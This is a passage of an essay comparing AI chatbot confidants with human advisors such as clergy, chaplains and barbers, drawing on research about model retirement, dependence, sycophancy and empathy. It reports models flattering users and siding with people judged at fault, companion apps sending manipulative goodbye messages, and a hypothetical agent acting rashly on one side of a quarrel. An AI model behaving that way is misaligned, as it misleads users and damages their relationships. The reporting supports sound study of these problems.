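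A lonely user cannot talk to a retired model if its weights are stored but nobody runs them. Anthropic kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying subscribers, but says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it is not committing to do the same for every model.

Advance notice seems to help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, and the effect was stronger among those more attached. But a replacement model may not last long either. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it pointed to the improved personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

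### Same name, new model

A company can replace the model behind a companion app while keeping the same name and saved chats. Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that only the record of the relationship then continues, because the company has replaced the other participant. When a doctor retires, by contrast, the patient knows that they are starting a relationship with a new doctor.

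The old model did not remember the man either. Two years of conversation had not changed its weights, and it relied on the same notes and old chats that the new model now receives. Changing the model keeps that record but alters how the chatbot responds to it, including its humour and what it leaves unchallenged. He may lose little if he mostly used the chatbot to keep track of his drinking, but he may lose nearly everything he cared about if he valued its company.

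When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users kept the app and their companion's name. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that the change led users to feel that their companion's identity had not survived, and that this perception predicted mourning. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* similarly tells ChatGPT users that earlier conversations can carry over but tone and style may change.

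A chatbot's behavior can change even if the user keeps choosing the same model. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI reversed it within days. By September, ChatGPT could also switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons for this, but the switch could happen just as someone began to confide.

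People change as well. After a stroke, a priest may remember everything but be short-tempered for the first time in his life. His parishioners would still regard him as the same man, because they know what happened to him and can see him living with it. Lange objects to AI companions because an outside party can rewrite them at will, and the user cannot take this up with the companion, which did not make the decision.

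A new priest who inherits his predecessor's notes is the closest human parallel to an updated chatbot. He has information about his parishioners but no relationship with them yet, and church rules forbid the notes from including anything said in confession. He may also learn things that a parishioner meant only for the old priest. But she knows that he is a different person, and she can decide how much to tell him. She may still be able to phone the old priest, and the rest of the congregation remembers her too. For some people, the lasting relationship may be with the parish more than with any one priest.

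### Where AI could do better

A chatbot could provide better informational continuity than any human advisor. It could keep every conversation for decades, pass them to each new model and let the user correct mistakes. It could also help with management continuity by tracking a treatment plan and, with the user's permission, sending updates to a clinic that accepts them.

An AI confidant is much weaker at observing the user between conversations, because it mostly knows what the user tells it. A smartwatch could supply data on sleep and movement, but the user would have to agree to the monitoring, and the data would not show, for example, that he had stopped speaking to his brother.

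Whether a relationship with an AI confidant continues depends on the company that runs the model. A company could technically run one model unchanged for thirty years, but Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number, which gives companies a reason to retire old ones. Wu calculates that GPT-4o spent 641 days in ChatGPT from release to retirement, less than a third of a six-year parish term. A bishop can also disrupt a relationship by moving the priest to another town, but he can't change how the priest talks.

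Users have looked for ways around this control. Some write detailed instructions to keep a companion's behaviour stable or move it to another platform, according to *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026). In October 2026 a supporter of GPT-4o proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report by 量子位 on the campaign to save the model. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model for as long as they liked. Their copy would also keep the model's faults, including any tendency to flatter, and OpenAI could no longer correct them.

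### Dependence

Continuity has costs. An abusive advisor can exploit years of trust, and someone who relies on one listener may stop looking for others.

Several studies link heavy chatbot use to dependence, but none shows clearly which causes the other. In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more were more emotionally dependent on it. Another study, cited by Do and colleagues, found that people with fewer offline contacts were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and that this use was associated with lower well-being.

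The qualities that make a chatbot dependable can also make it hard to leave. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examined Reddit discussions in which people valued AI because it was always available and they did not feel they were burdening anyone. The same discussions raised concerns about dependency. A conversation with a barber, by contrast, has to end when his next customer is due.

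Some companion apps are designed to keep users talking after they say goodbye. Many replied to goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages, which in some cases increased activity after the goodbye as much as 14-fold, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Activity after a goodbye is normally low, so the extra time was probably smaller than the multiple suggests, but the tactic works against someone who is trying to leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who felt guilty about abandoning a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle, and reports that some companions describe themselves as hurt by this.

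Grief when a chatbot disappears does not by itself show that the relationship was harmful. People also grieve when a priest dies, even if knowing him was good for them. Julian De Freitas, who led the Harvard research, told Boles that attachment to an AI can make people more resilient, and that the risk is that it leaves them vulnerable to what the company does. To show harmful dependence, researchers would need evidence that continuing to use the chatbot made people cope less well or see less of others.

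Attempts to reduce dependence can cause the break that hurts dependent users. Half of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues collected happened partly or wholly because of safety or regulation. OpenAI presented lower "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and the Chinese rules had a similar aim. One Chinese student who had talked to the same companion for two years learned on 3 July that it would be gone on 15 July. A company could reduce the harm by closing a companion to new users first and giving existing users months to wind down.

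## Knowing the person's circumstances and acting on them

*Local knowledge* is what an advisor knows about someone from sources other than that person. A listener who hears only the person's own account can remain unaware of what it leaves out, even after ten years of conversation. A pastor or barber can often fill some of those gaps because they live among the people the person talks about.

Community advisors learn some of a person's circumstances by seeing changes in behaviour. The Appalachian bar owner could see how much his regular drank, whereas a man who describes his drinking to a chatbot can report half the real amount.

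An advisor may also know the other people involved. Suppose a woman complains to her priest that her brother never helps with their elderly father. The priest may know that the brother works nights and has a disabled son. If the priest talks to the brother, he may also hear that the brother twice offered to take their father in and she refused. The priest then has two accounts to compare, although he may have promised to keep both private.

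Local knowledge also includes knowing which nearby services will help. A directory may list three shelters, but a neighbour who has tried them may know that one never answers the phone on Fridays and another turns away people with dogs. Many advisors lack this knowledge, as most of the clergy in Blalock and Dew's small survey acknowledged.

### Practical help

The *power to act* is an advisor's ability to change someone's situation directly. An advisor might visit, bring food or money, find a bed for the night, or arrange a meeting between two people who aren't speaking. The person in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey whose husband had Alzheimer's might be able to go into hospital if five members of a congregation took turns sitting with him.

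Most American congregations offer some organized help. *Prevalence and Predictors of Mental Health Programming Among U.S. Religious Congregations* uses a nationally representative 2012 survey in which clergy, staff or other informants described 1,327 congregations.

| What the congregation did | Share of congregations |
|---|---|
| Sponsored social service programmes | 83% |
| Assessed the needs of its community | 57% |
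| Held groups, classes or events on substance use problems | 38% |
| Hosted a speaker from a social service organization | 31% |
| Held groups, classes or events to support people with mental illness | 23% |
| Employed someone who spent over a quarter of their working time on social services | 14% |

Larger congregations did more, so 92% of people who attended services belonged to a congregation that sponsored social services.

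These figures show that help is widespread, but not how much a particular person in trouble receives. A congregation that runs a food bank may have nobody free to sit with a man who has Alzheimer's. The survey also misses informal help, such as a member bringing someone a meal.

Other advisors give practical help too. Many of the hairdressers Cowen studied helped customers outside working hours, and the healers in the COSIMPO trial housed their patients.

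Help from a community can be hard to accept because other people see it. A family whose neighbours bring food every evening cannot easily hide that something is wrong, and a woman who left the church after her divorce may not want to ask it for money.

### One side of a quarrel

An AI confidant usually receives only one person's account of a quarrel. It may also show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

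Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human judges. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, humans endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The paper reports that the models' average rate was 48% higher, which would be 87% if this means percentage points, as its chart labels suggest.

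The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the vote had gone against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The human figure was zero only because of how the posts were chosen, and individual readers would sometimes have disagreed with the vote.

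The Reddit voters had also read only the writer's side, and they still concluded that the writer was at fault, so missing information cannot explain why the models disagreed with them so often.

Missing information is a separate problem, and it would affect even a completely honest chatbot. Suppose 100 husbands describe a quarrel, and half of them were mainly at fault:

- Of the 50 who were not at fault, 45 tell a story that puts the blame on their wives.
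- Of the 50 who were at fault, 35 tell a similar story.
- The chatbot therefore receives 80 stories that blame the wife, and 45 of them, or 56%, are right.

Such a story should raise the chatbot's confidence that the husband was not at fault only from 50% to 56%. If the chatbot told all 80 husbands they were in the right, it would mislead 35 of them.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots 1,000 pairs of stories, each pair telling the same conflict from opposite sides, and required a verdict on whether the writer was in the wrong. In one pair, a 15-year-old was angry at their mother for going to a sports bar without making dinner, and the mother asked whether she was wrong to take a "much-needed night" out with her coworkers. The paper uses this pair as an example of a model finding neither writer in the wrong.

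Klem and Peters tested the consumer apps and also the programming interfaces that software developers use to reach the same models.

| Model | Cleared both sides, consumer app | Cleared both sides, developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Three of the four models were more likely to clear both sides of blame in the public app than in the developer version. Most sycophancy research tests the developer version, so it may understate the sycophancy that ordinary users encounter.

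In some of these cases, the chatbots may have cleared both sides for reasons other than flattery. They had to give a verdict without an explanation, so they couldn't reply that it depended on the other person's account. Each story may also have left out whatever counted against its writer, in which case an honest judge could clear both. A pastor who heard both stories could notice where they contradicted each other and ask about it.

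### Effects on apologies

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how agreement affects people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an endorsing or critical chatbot.

In the live conversations, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or take other steps to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Participants still rated the endorsing replies better and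 were more likely to want advice from the same source again.

The experiments had no neutral group, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did include a neutral AI that presented several perspectives. Its main finding, stated in the title, is about how people experience human company rather than whether they apologize.

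In the live experiment, the researchers also had only the participant's side of the conflict, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because outside judges had already decided that the person was at fault, but the participants had no real relationship at stake. None of the experiments followed people to see whether they reconciled.

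### Whether newer models do better

Newer models seem to have improved, though unevenly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude commonly agreed that an absent person was in the wrong on the user's word alone, or helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

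This 25% is lower than Cheng and colleagues' 51% partly because Cheng's team chose posts whose writers were in the wrong, whereas Anthropic looked at all kinds of relationship questions. The difference therefore does not mean that Claude's sycophancy halved.

Anthropic found that users argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and that sycophancy was twice as common when users argued (18% against 9%). It trained later models on invented relationship conversations in which the user pushes back. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic was testing its own product with its own grader, and it acknowledges that other changes to the model may have contributed to the improvement.

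The rate was even higher in conversations about spirituality, at 38%. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* suggests that chatbots may choose theological arguments that suit the user's views, while a human guide might challenge those views.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) later compared eight models from several companies. In each conversation, a simulated user sent five messages, adding pressure along the way. Grok 4.6 gave in or flattered the user in 26% of conversations, the lowest rate, GPT-6 Astra in 27%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%, the highest. These failures were most common in conversations about family, friends and social life. The researchers deliberately kept difficult scenarios, so the rates are useful for comparing models but do not show how often models fail this way in ordinary conversations.

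In that study, 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test that stops at one answer would miss most of them. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drift in romantic advice. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash accepted more of the user's assumptions after a follow-up as simple as "Are you sure?", although human and automated scores of this often disagreed.

Companies can reduce sycophancy with instructions, but the replies may turn cold. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to prioritize accuracy, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27% to 3%. In separate scenarios that tested emotional support, its failure rate rose from 1% to 15%, mostly because it ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, while its failure rate on emotional support rose from 5% to 42%. A longer instruction that asked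 for both warmth and firmness reduced sycophancy to 8% for Astra and 25% for Gemini without making either model colder. The researchers had tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a training method for reducing social sycophancy. It reports excessive criticism alongside sycophancy so that readers can see the trade-off between them.

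Part of the measured sycophancy may be a matter of tone. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), human comments scored higher on sycophancy after they were rewritten to sound more open to the other person's view, even though their conclusions stayed the same. Klem and Peters' paired verdicts avoid this problem because they don't depend on tone.

The most recent improvement in sycophancy among Claude models looks small. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 for sycophancy and Opus 5 at 1.77, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The audit covered sycophancy in general, so it does not show how either model responds to questions about a marriage.

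### A husband's complaint

Suppose a husband says his wife has turned cold. She snaps at him about money, has missed dinner four times in two weeks, and slept at her sister's on Saturday. He wants to know whether to give her an ultimatum.

The husband's pastor knows both him and his wife. He has visited the wife's mother in a hospice twenty miles away, which the husband has not mentioned. The wife has also told the pastor in confidence that she found a loan her husband had hidden from her. The pastor can't repeat that, but he can ask the husband about their finances and when he last went to the hospice with his wife. He can also find someone to share the driving and offer to meet with them both.

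A chatbot receives only the husband's account of his cold wife. A good one would ask what else is happening in her life and what she would say about the money. If he answered honestly, it could give him much the same advice as the pastor. If he said nothing had changed, it would have no way to find out about the hospice or the loan. A sycophantic chatbot might help him write the ultimatum without asking any questions.

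Now suppose the pastor has been the husband's friend since school, and they go fishing every month. Most of what the pastor knows about the wife comes from those trips, where the husband has said for years that she is moody and careless with money. The pastor has never asked for her version because he thinks he already knows it. His local knowledge makes him more confident in his judgment of the couple, but no fairer to her. In the worst cases, clergy with such one-sided knowledge side with a violent husband.

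An outsider may give a fairer hearing here. A counsellor from another town would probably ask about the money early on, and the wife may speak more freely to someone who isn't friends with her husband. A chatbot has no friendship with him to protect either, and she could give it her account at midnight. But Klem and Peters' results suggest a fair chance that it would tell her, too, that she was not at fault, whatever she had done.

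A human advisor's flattery can be just as harmful as an AI's. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written every reply. The label did not significantly change how much endorsement reduced participants' willingness to apologize. Participants trusted the supposed human more, so they may be more likely to go back to a flattering friend than to a flattering AI.

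The human judges in these studies were mostly strangers online. Nobody appears to have tested whether chatbots flatter people more than their friends or clergy do, which would require giving all three the same complaint.

### Substitutes for local knowledge

The simplest substitute is to ask the user for the other side. A chatbot could ask the husband how his wife would describe the past two weeks. His answer would give only his idea of her view, and it would reveal a little more about her to the company without her consent. Asking might still help, since Cheng and colleagues found that endorsing replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often than critical ones did.

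A chatbot could also invite both spouses to give their accounts and spot contradictions, as the pastor can, but the company running it would then hold a record of the marriage from both sides. If the couple divorced, either spouse's lawyer might try to obtain that record, and the *Heppner* ruling suggests that a court might not treat it as privileged. A wife who was afraid of her husband could not write honestly if he might see her answers.

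Directories of local services require users to reveal much less about themselves, because someone looking for a shelter has to give a town but not a name. It is harder to find out which services answer. Users could report that nobody picked up or that the waiting list had closed, and the chatbot could pass this on without saying who had reported it. In a village with one women's refuge, however, even an anonymous report might identify someone. A directory must also record what services charge. Anthropic found that some users had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, and a list of private counsellors would be little use to them.

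Shared records would come closest to giving a chatbot what the pastor knows, but they would also intrude most on privacy. If clinics, schools and housing offices pooled their files, a chatbot might learn about the hospice without being told. It would also be reading the wife's records to advise her husband. People who expected this might tell their doctors less. The pastor may be indiscreet too, but nobody can search or copy his memory.

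A narrower version would use only records the user chose to connect, such as his calendar and bank account. The bank account would show the loan, so a man hiding the loan would have good reason not to connect the account.

An *AI agent*, meaning a model that can carry out tasks in other software, could provide some practical help. Limbic Access already submits referrals for people who ask an NHS service for therapy. A more general agent could phone five shelters, fill in a benefits claim and book a doctor's appointment for a user. It would need the user's identity, access to the user's accounts and permission to tell strangers why the user needs help. It would also usually be spending the user's money, so for someone with no savings and an empty fridge it could apply for aid, while a congregation could spend its own money and a neighbour could bring dinner.

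Agents also make one-sided accounts more dangerous. A chatbot that wrongly sides with the husband gives him bad advice, which he may ignore by morning, but an agent could send his wife the ultimatum at 2 a.m. or empty the joint account. Pulipaka and colleagues counted a model as failing when it proposed or drafted something out of proportion to the evidence, but they did not test agents that could carry it out. A pastor woken at that hour would probably tell the husband to sleep on it. An agent could hold the message until morning and ask him again, but the company running it might then have a copy of an ultimatum that his wife never received.

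## Confiding in someone who can be burdened

When a desperate husband wakes a pastor at 2 a.m., the pastor gives up a night's sleep to help, a sacrifice a chatbot doesn't have to make. Some chaplains regard this sacrifice as part of the help. For many users, though, the main attraction of AI is that confiding in it burdens no one. Not wanting to burden anyone was the most common reason for turning to AI in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey. One Reddit user quoted by Huang and colleagues wrote, "I don't want to burden my friends with what I'm going through," and added that keeping it in only made it worse.

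### Chaplains who built chatbots

In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026), Wester, Cox and colleagues asked 18 university chaplains in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to build chatbots and talk about the experience. Each session lasted about an hour. The chaplains used GPT Builder, a web page for customizing ChatGPT without programming. They made one chatbot for any student who might come to them and three for invented students: Maya, whose sense of identity was changing; Leo, who was grieving; and Samira, who wanted support in her faith. They then tested the chatbots by typing what such students might say.

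The researchers sorted the chaplains' remarks into four themes:

- *Listening.* Chaplains let the student lead and often stay silent, whereas the chatbots answered every message at once.
- *Connecting.* Chaplains rely on sharing a room with the student, on faces and tone of voice, and on small signals such as a pride ribbon.
- *Carrying.* Chaplains take on some of the student's worry and stay with the student while things are bad.
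- *Wanting.* The chatbots kept asking for more information and wrote too much. One chaplain remarked that a short message about a mother's death brings back 300 words.

Developers could fix some of this by making a chatbot slower and less talkative, but it is harder to make one that helps people carry their burdens. One chaplain said people usually find the solution in themselves, "but it's about getting help to carry that". Another said an AI "doesn't know what it's like to suffer humanly". A third said a chatbot takes no responsibility for what it tells people, because it doesn't care about them.

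Sharing a burden depends mainly on whether the listener is affected by it, which requires neither the same experience nor a legal duty. A chaplain whose own mother is alive can still be upset when a student's mother dies, and an adviser can be legally responsible for advice without caring about the client.

The study is better evidence of what chaplains value than of what students need, because no students took part. The sample was small, and chaplains have a professional interest in concluding that software can't do their job. They spent only about five minutes on each chatbot, and several voiced the same doubts before they had built anything. One chaplain reported that some students had already talked to Snapchat's AI, seemed to find it helpful and came for counselling anyway, but students for whom the AI was enough would not have come.

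### How people rate a machine's sympathy

People usually rate written replies from AI as more empathic than those from humans. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), human replies averaged 3.71 for empathy, while replies from three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. The paper also cites a pooled estimate from 19 earlier results, in which AI replies scored 0.54 standard deviations higher. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, about 70% of AI replies would score above the average human reply.

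Most of this research concerns single pieces of text. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a review of 15 similar comparisons in health care, which often used unvalidated measures and raters who were not the patients.

People usually rate a reply lower when they are told a machine wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked participants to describe a difficult situation, then gave them a reply from a person or an AI and told them, sometimes falsely, which had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they were told a reply came from an AI. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by either.

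Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people value a reply more when they believe a human wrote it. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told participants that a human had written some of them. Participants found those replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected on their own that the supposed human had used AI also rated the reply lower.

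This seems to support the chaplains, since the label mattered most where the reply claimed to share a feeling. But some of the penalty probably reflects a general distrust of AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an AI label lowered ratings of medical advice by 0.27 standard deviations for empathy and 0.28 for reliability, even though medical advice doesn't have to come from someone who can suffer to be reliable.

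The penalty may also be smaller than these studies suggest. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate advice to a friend facing a breakup, labelled as written by either an AI or a human. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the label made no significant difference to any rating. Participants may not have noticed it, since the researchers excluded 288 other people who could not correctly recall their instructions. In the second experiment, with 500 participants, they repeated the label on every page, and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.91 for advice labelled as human.

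The label also lowered emotional empathy scores from 3.41 to 3.08. Participants based these scores on whether the author seemed to have experienced "similar emotions or situations". The effects on the other two kinds of empathy, understanding how the friend felt and wanting to help, were smaller and did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. People seem more willing to believe that a machine understands them than that it feels anything similar. However, the participants were judging advice to somebody else and may not have needed comfort themselves.

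### Choosing a human anyway

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants repeatedly chose whether to receive a reply from a human or an AI. They then rated the replies they received on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | How often people chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (points) |
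|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults, imagined troubles | Student research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| 196 students, imagined troubles | Student research assistants | 58% | 0.83 |
| 195 students, imagined good and bad events | Crisis responders and others chosen for their empathy | 62% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults, events in their own lives | Other people recruited online | 58% | 0.26 |

The preference for humans was consistent but modest, and about a quarter of the adults chose AI most of the time. The AI's lead shrank when skilled people wrote the human replies. Participants also rated only replies from the source they had picked, so the AI may have benefited because people brought it the troubles they thought suited it. The people who wrote the human replies were all strangers to the participants, and a reply from a participant's sister might have scored quite differently.

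One explanation for the preference is that people use sympathy to judge what to expect from someone later. Perry (2026) argues in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* that empathy conveys effort, which makes it a "costly signal", one that is believable because it is hard to fake. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) similarly proposes that human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment. If a colleague misses her train to hear about a man's divorce, he can reasonably expect her to help him again.

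Wenger and colleagues' results partly support this theory. The more effort participants thought had gone into a reply, the more empathic they found it, and in two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for human replies. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, by 0.78 points on a five-point scale in the study with 196 students. They may have been judging effort by how thorough the text looked. If so, people respond to the appearance of effort even when writing the reply took none, although they may stop as they get used to long, attentive messages from software.

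### Confiding in acquaintances and machines

People often avoid burdening those closest to them, even without a chatbot to turn to. For *Someone to Talk To* (2017), the sociologist Mario Small followed a group of graduate students, then checked his findings against national data on American adults. He found that people often confide in acquaintances, and sometimes in strangers, while deliberately avoiding close friends and relatives. Close relationships come with expectations, so a student who tells her mother she may drop out also has to deal with her mother's alarm. People in Small's research also looked for someone who would understand the particular problem, or confided in whoever was there when it came up.

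Small's findings help explain why a barber or a chaplain can be easier to talk to than a brother. An acquaintance may be less upset than a mother but can still be moved, and someone who has been through a divorce may be moved more than most. The findings therefore don't show that people want a listener who cannot be affected at all.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, cite a 2014 study by Lucas and colleagues as evidence that people often disclose more to virtual agents than to other people because they worry less about judgment. They also cite a 2018 study by Ho and colleagues in which people felt as good after disclosing to a chatbot as after disclosing to a person. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes similar evidence that talking about emotions for 25 minutes benefited people whether they believed they were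 talking to a human or an AI. Some of the benefit that people credit to the listener may therefore come from putting a trouble into words.

*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with a total of 3,341 employed American adults. The first three tested the role of judgment when participants dealt with minor slights and rude remarks, some imagined and some real. Those who received support from an AI feared negative judgment less than those who received it from a person, which partly explained why they felt better afterwards. In the other three studies, AI helpers exceeded people's expectations of empathy more than human helpers did, which made the AI's support seem more effective. The studies measured well-being immediately after the exchange and did not cover serious troubles such as bereavement.

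Fear of judgment is different from fear of being a burden. A man may be sure that his sister won't think less of him for drinking again and still not want to keep her awake with worry. The experiments on disclosure mostly show that machines relieve the fear of judgment, which doesn't establish whether people are better off when they spare others the worry.

### What carrying costs clergy

The worry that listeners have limits is reasonable. *The Gap in Mental Health Service Utilization Among United Methodist Clergy* (Biru, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of Methodist clergy in North Carolina, in which 73% of those invited took part. Of the 1,489 respondents, 222 (15%) had elevated symptoms of depression or anxiety. Earlier work cited in the paper found higher rates of depressive symptoms in this group than among American adults in general.

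Nine in ten American congregation leaders say they would encourage a depressed person to see a mental health professional. Yet in a sample of 222 distressed clergy, 49% had not seen one in the past two years, including 23% who never had. Cost was probably not the main obstacle, because 98% had health insurance. Biru and colleagues suggest that clergy may fear looking unfit to lead or short of faith. Clergy are not unusually reluctant to seek care, though. Biru and colleagues consider the clergy's rate comparable to the 55% and 56% they cite for Americans with mental illness who went without care in the past year.

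The survey also found that distressed clergy seldom confide in their congregations. Of the 206 who answered the question, a third never talked to their congregation about private problems, and another half did so only once in a while. Those who felt loved and cared for by their congregation "very often" were more likely to have had recent professional help than those who felt it "fairly often". Support from members may make it easier for a minister to admit needing treatment, but the survey measured support and professional help at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

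These figures don't show how much of the distress comes from hearing other people's troubles. Clergy also preach, manage budgets and raise money, often without training. If counselling causes much of the distress, a chatbot that took some of the late-night conversations could help ministers as well as the people who confide in them. Inzlicht and colleagues point out that people tire of empathizing and favour their own group, while ChatGPT did neither in their informal tests.

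### Whether a listener has to be affected

The chaplains' remarks suggest a stronger claim than that people prefer human company. It can be set out as an argument:

1. To console someone is to share the weight of their trouble, as well as to make them feel better.
2. A listener can share that weight only by being affected.
3. An AI confidant cannot be affected.
4. Therefore an AI confidant cannot console anyone, however good its words are.

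Inzlicht and colleagues would dispute the opening premise, because they judge expressions of empathy by whether the recipient feels understood and cared for. Ordinary usage gives them some support, since people say that a psalm or a piece of music consoled them, though neither takes on any of their trouble. A defender of the argument can reply that a human being wrote the psalm. The psychologist Mark Thornton makes a similar point about AI in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, calling a chatbot's empathy "a synthesis of human empathy" drawn from the many people whose writing trained it. But none of those people knew about this widow or her husband. If their words can console her anyway, consolation does not require a listener who takes on her trouble, though a particular kind of consolation may.

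The link between sharing a weight and being affected is stronger, but it needs qualifying. When a chaplain goes home sad about a student's loss, the student is no longer the only person to whom it matters, though the chaplain's sadness is not subtracted from the student's. Too much feeling can undo this, because a student whose chaplain breaks down in tears may end up comforting the chaplain. A listener also doesn't have to be upset every time. An experienced hospice chaplain may feel calm during most conversations and still care enough to change her plans when a patient asks her to stay.

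Wenger and colleagues state flatly that AI lacks emotional experience, whereas Inzlicht and colleagues decline to debate whether a language model could ever be empathic. A chatbot's own words can't settle the question, because it learned from human writing how people express themselves when they are moved. The chaplains' case may not depend on the answer. Even if a model had some kind of feeling during a conversation, an ordinary chatbot does nothing further about it until the user writes again, while a chaplain may think about the student on the bus home.

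The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a chatbot can comfort people. Nobody has shown that it can keep them company through their troubles the way a person can.

### What the listener is and what the speaker believes

The labelling experiments cannot settle this dispute because they change only what people believe about the listener. Suppose a widow writes every evening for a year to a chatbot she believes is a parish volunteer. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that she would feel better supported than if she knew it was a chatbot. When she found out, she might well feel that she had been alone with her grief all year. Her relief was real, but she also wanted someone to actually be thinking of her. If only belief mattered, it would be best to keep deceiving her, which Inzlicht and colleagues reject as dishonest and manipulative.

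Suppose a woman thinks she is writing to a chatbot, but a volunteer reads every message and worries about her. His concern doesn't comfort her because she doesn't know about it. Still, if she writes that she has stopped eating, he may go to her house. A listener's concern can matter whatever the speaker believes, because it can lead the listener to act. Researchers could measure this by counting visits and calls in the following weeks, which are not captured by ratings of a single reply.

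### Whether the burden is real

Someone who confides in a chatbot to spare a friend may be right that the friend would feel burdened, or may be mistaken. Raveendhran and Foulk cite research showing that people who need support tend to underestimate how willing others are to give it. A chatbot can't correct that mistake by listening well. If a man believes his sister is tired of him and types to ChatGPT each night instead, he may feel better, but he never finds out whether she would have been glad to hear from him. He may take his relief as proof that he was right not to call.

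His sister loses something too. The psychologist Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds a relationship in which each can later turn to the other. If her brother never confides in her, she may hesitate to tell him about her own divorce. Ong also worries about "emotional offloading", in which people who always take their distress to AI don't learn to handle it themselves.

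One recent experiment offers indirect evidence that AI displaces this kind of contact. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported more in-person contact. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 participants answered that survey. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 42% reported little or no change.

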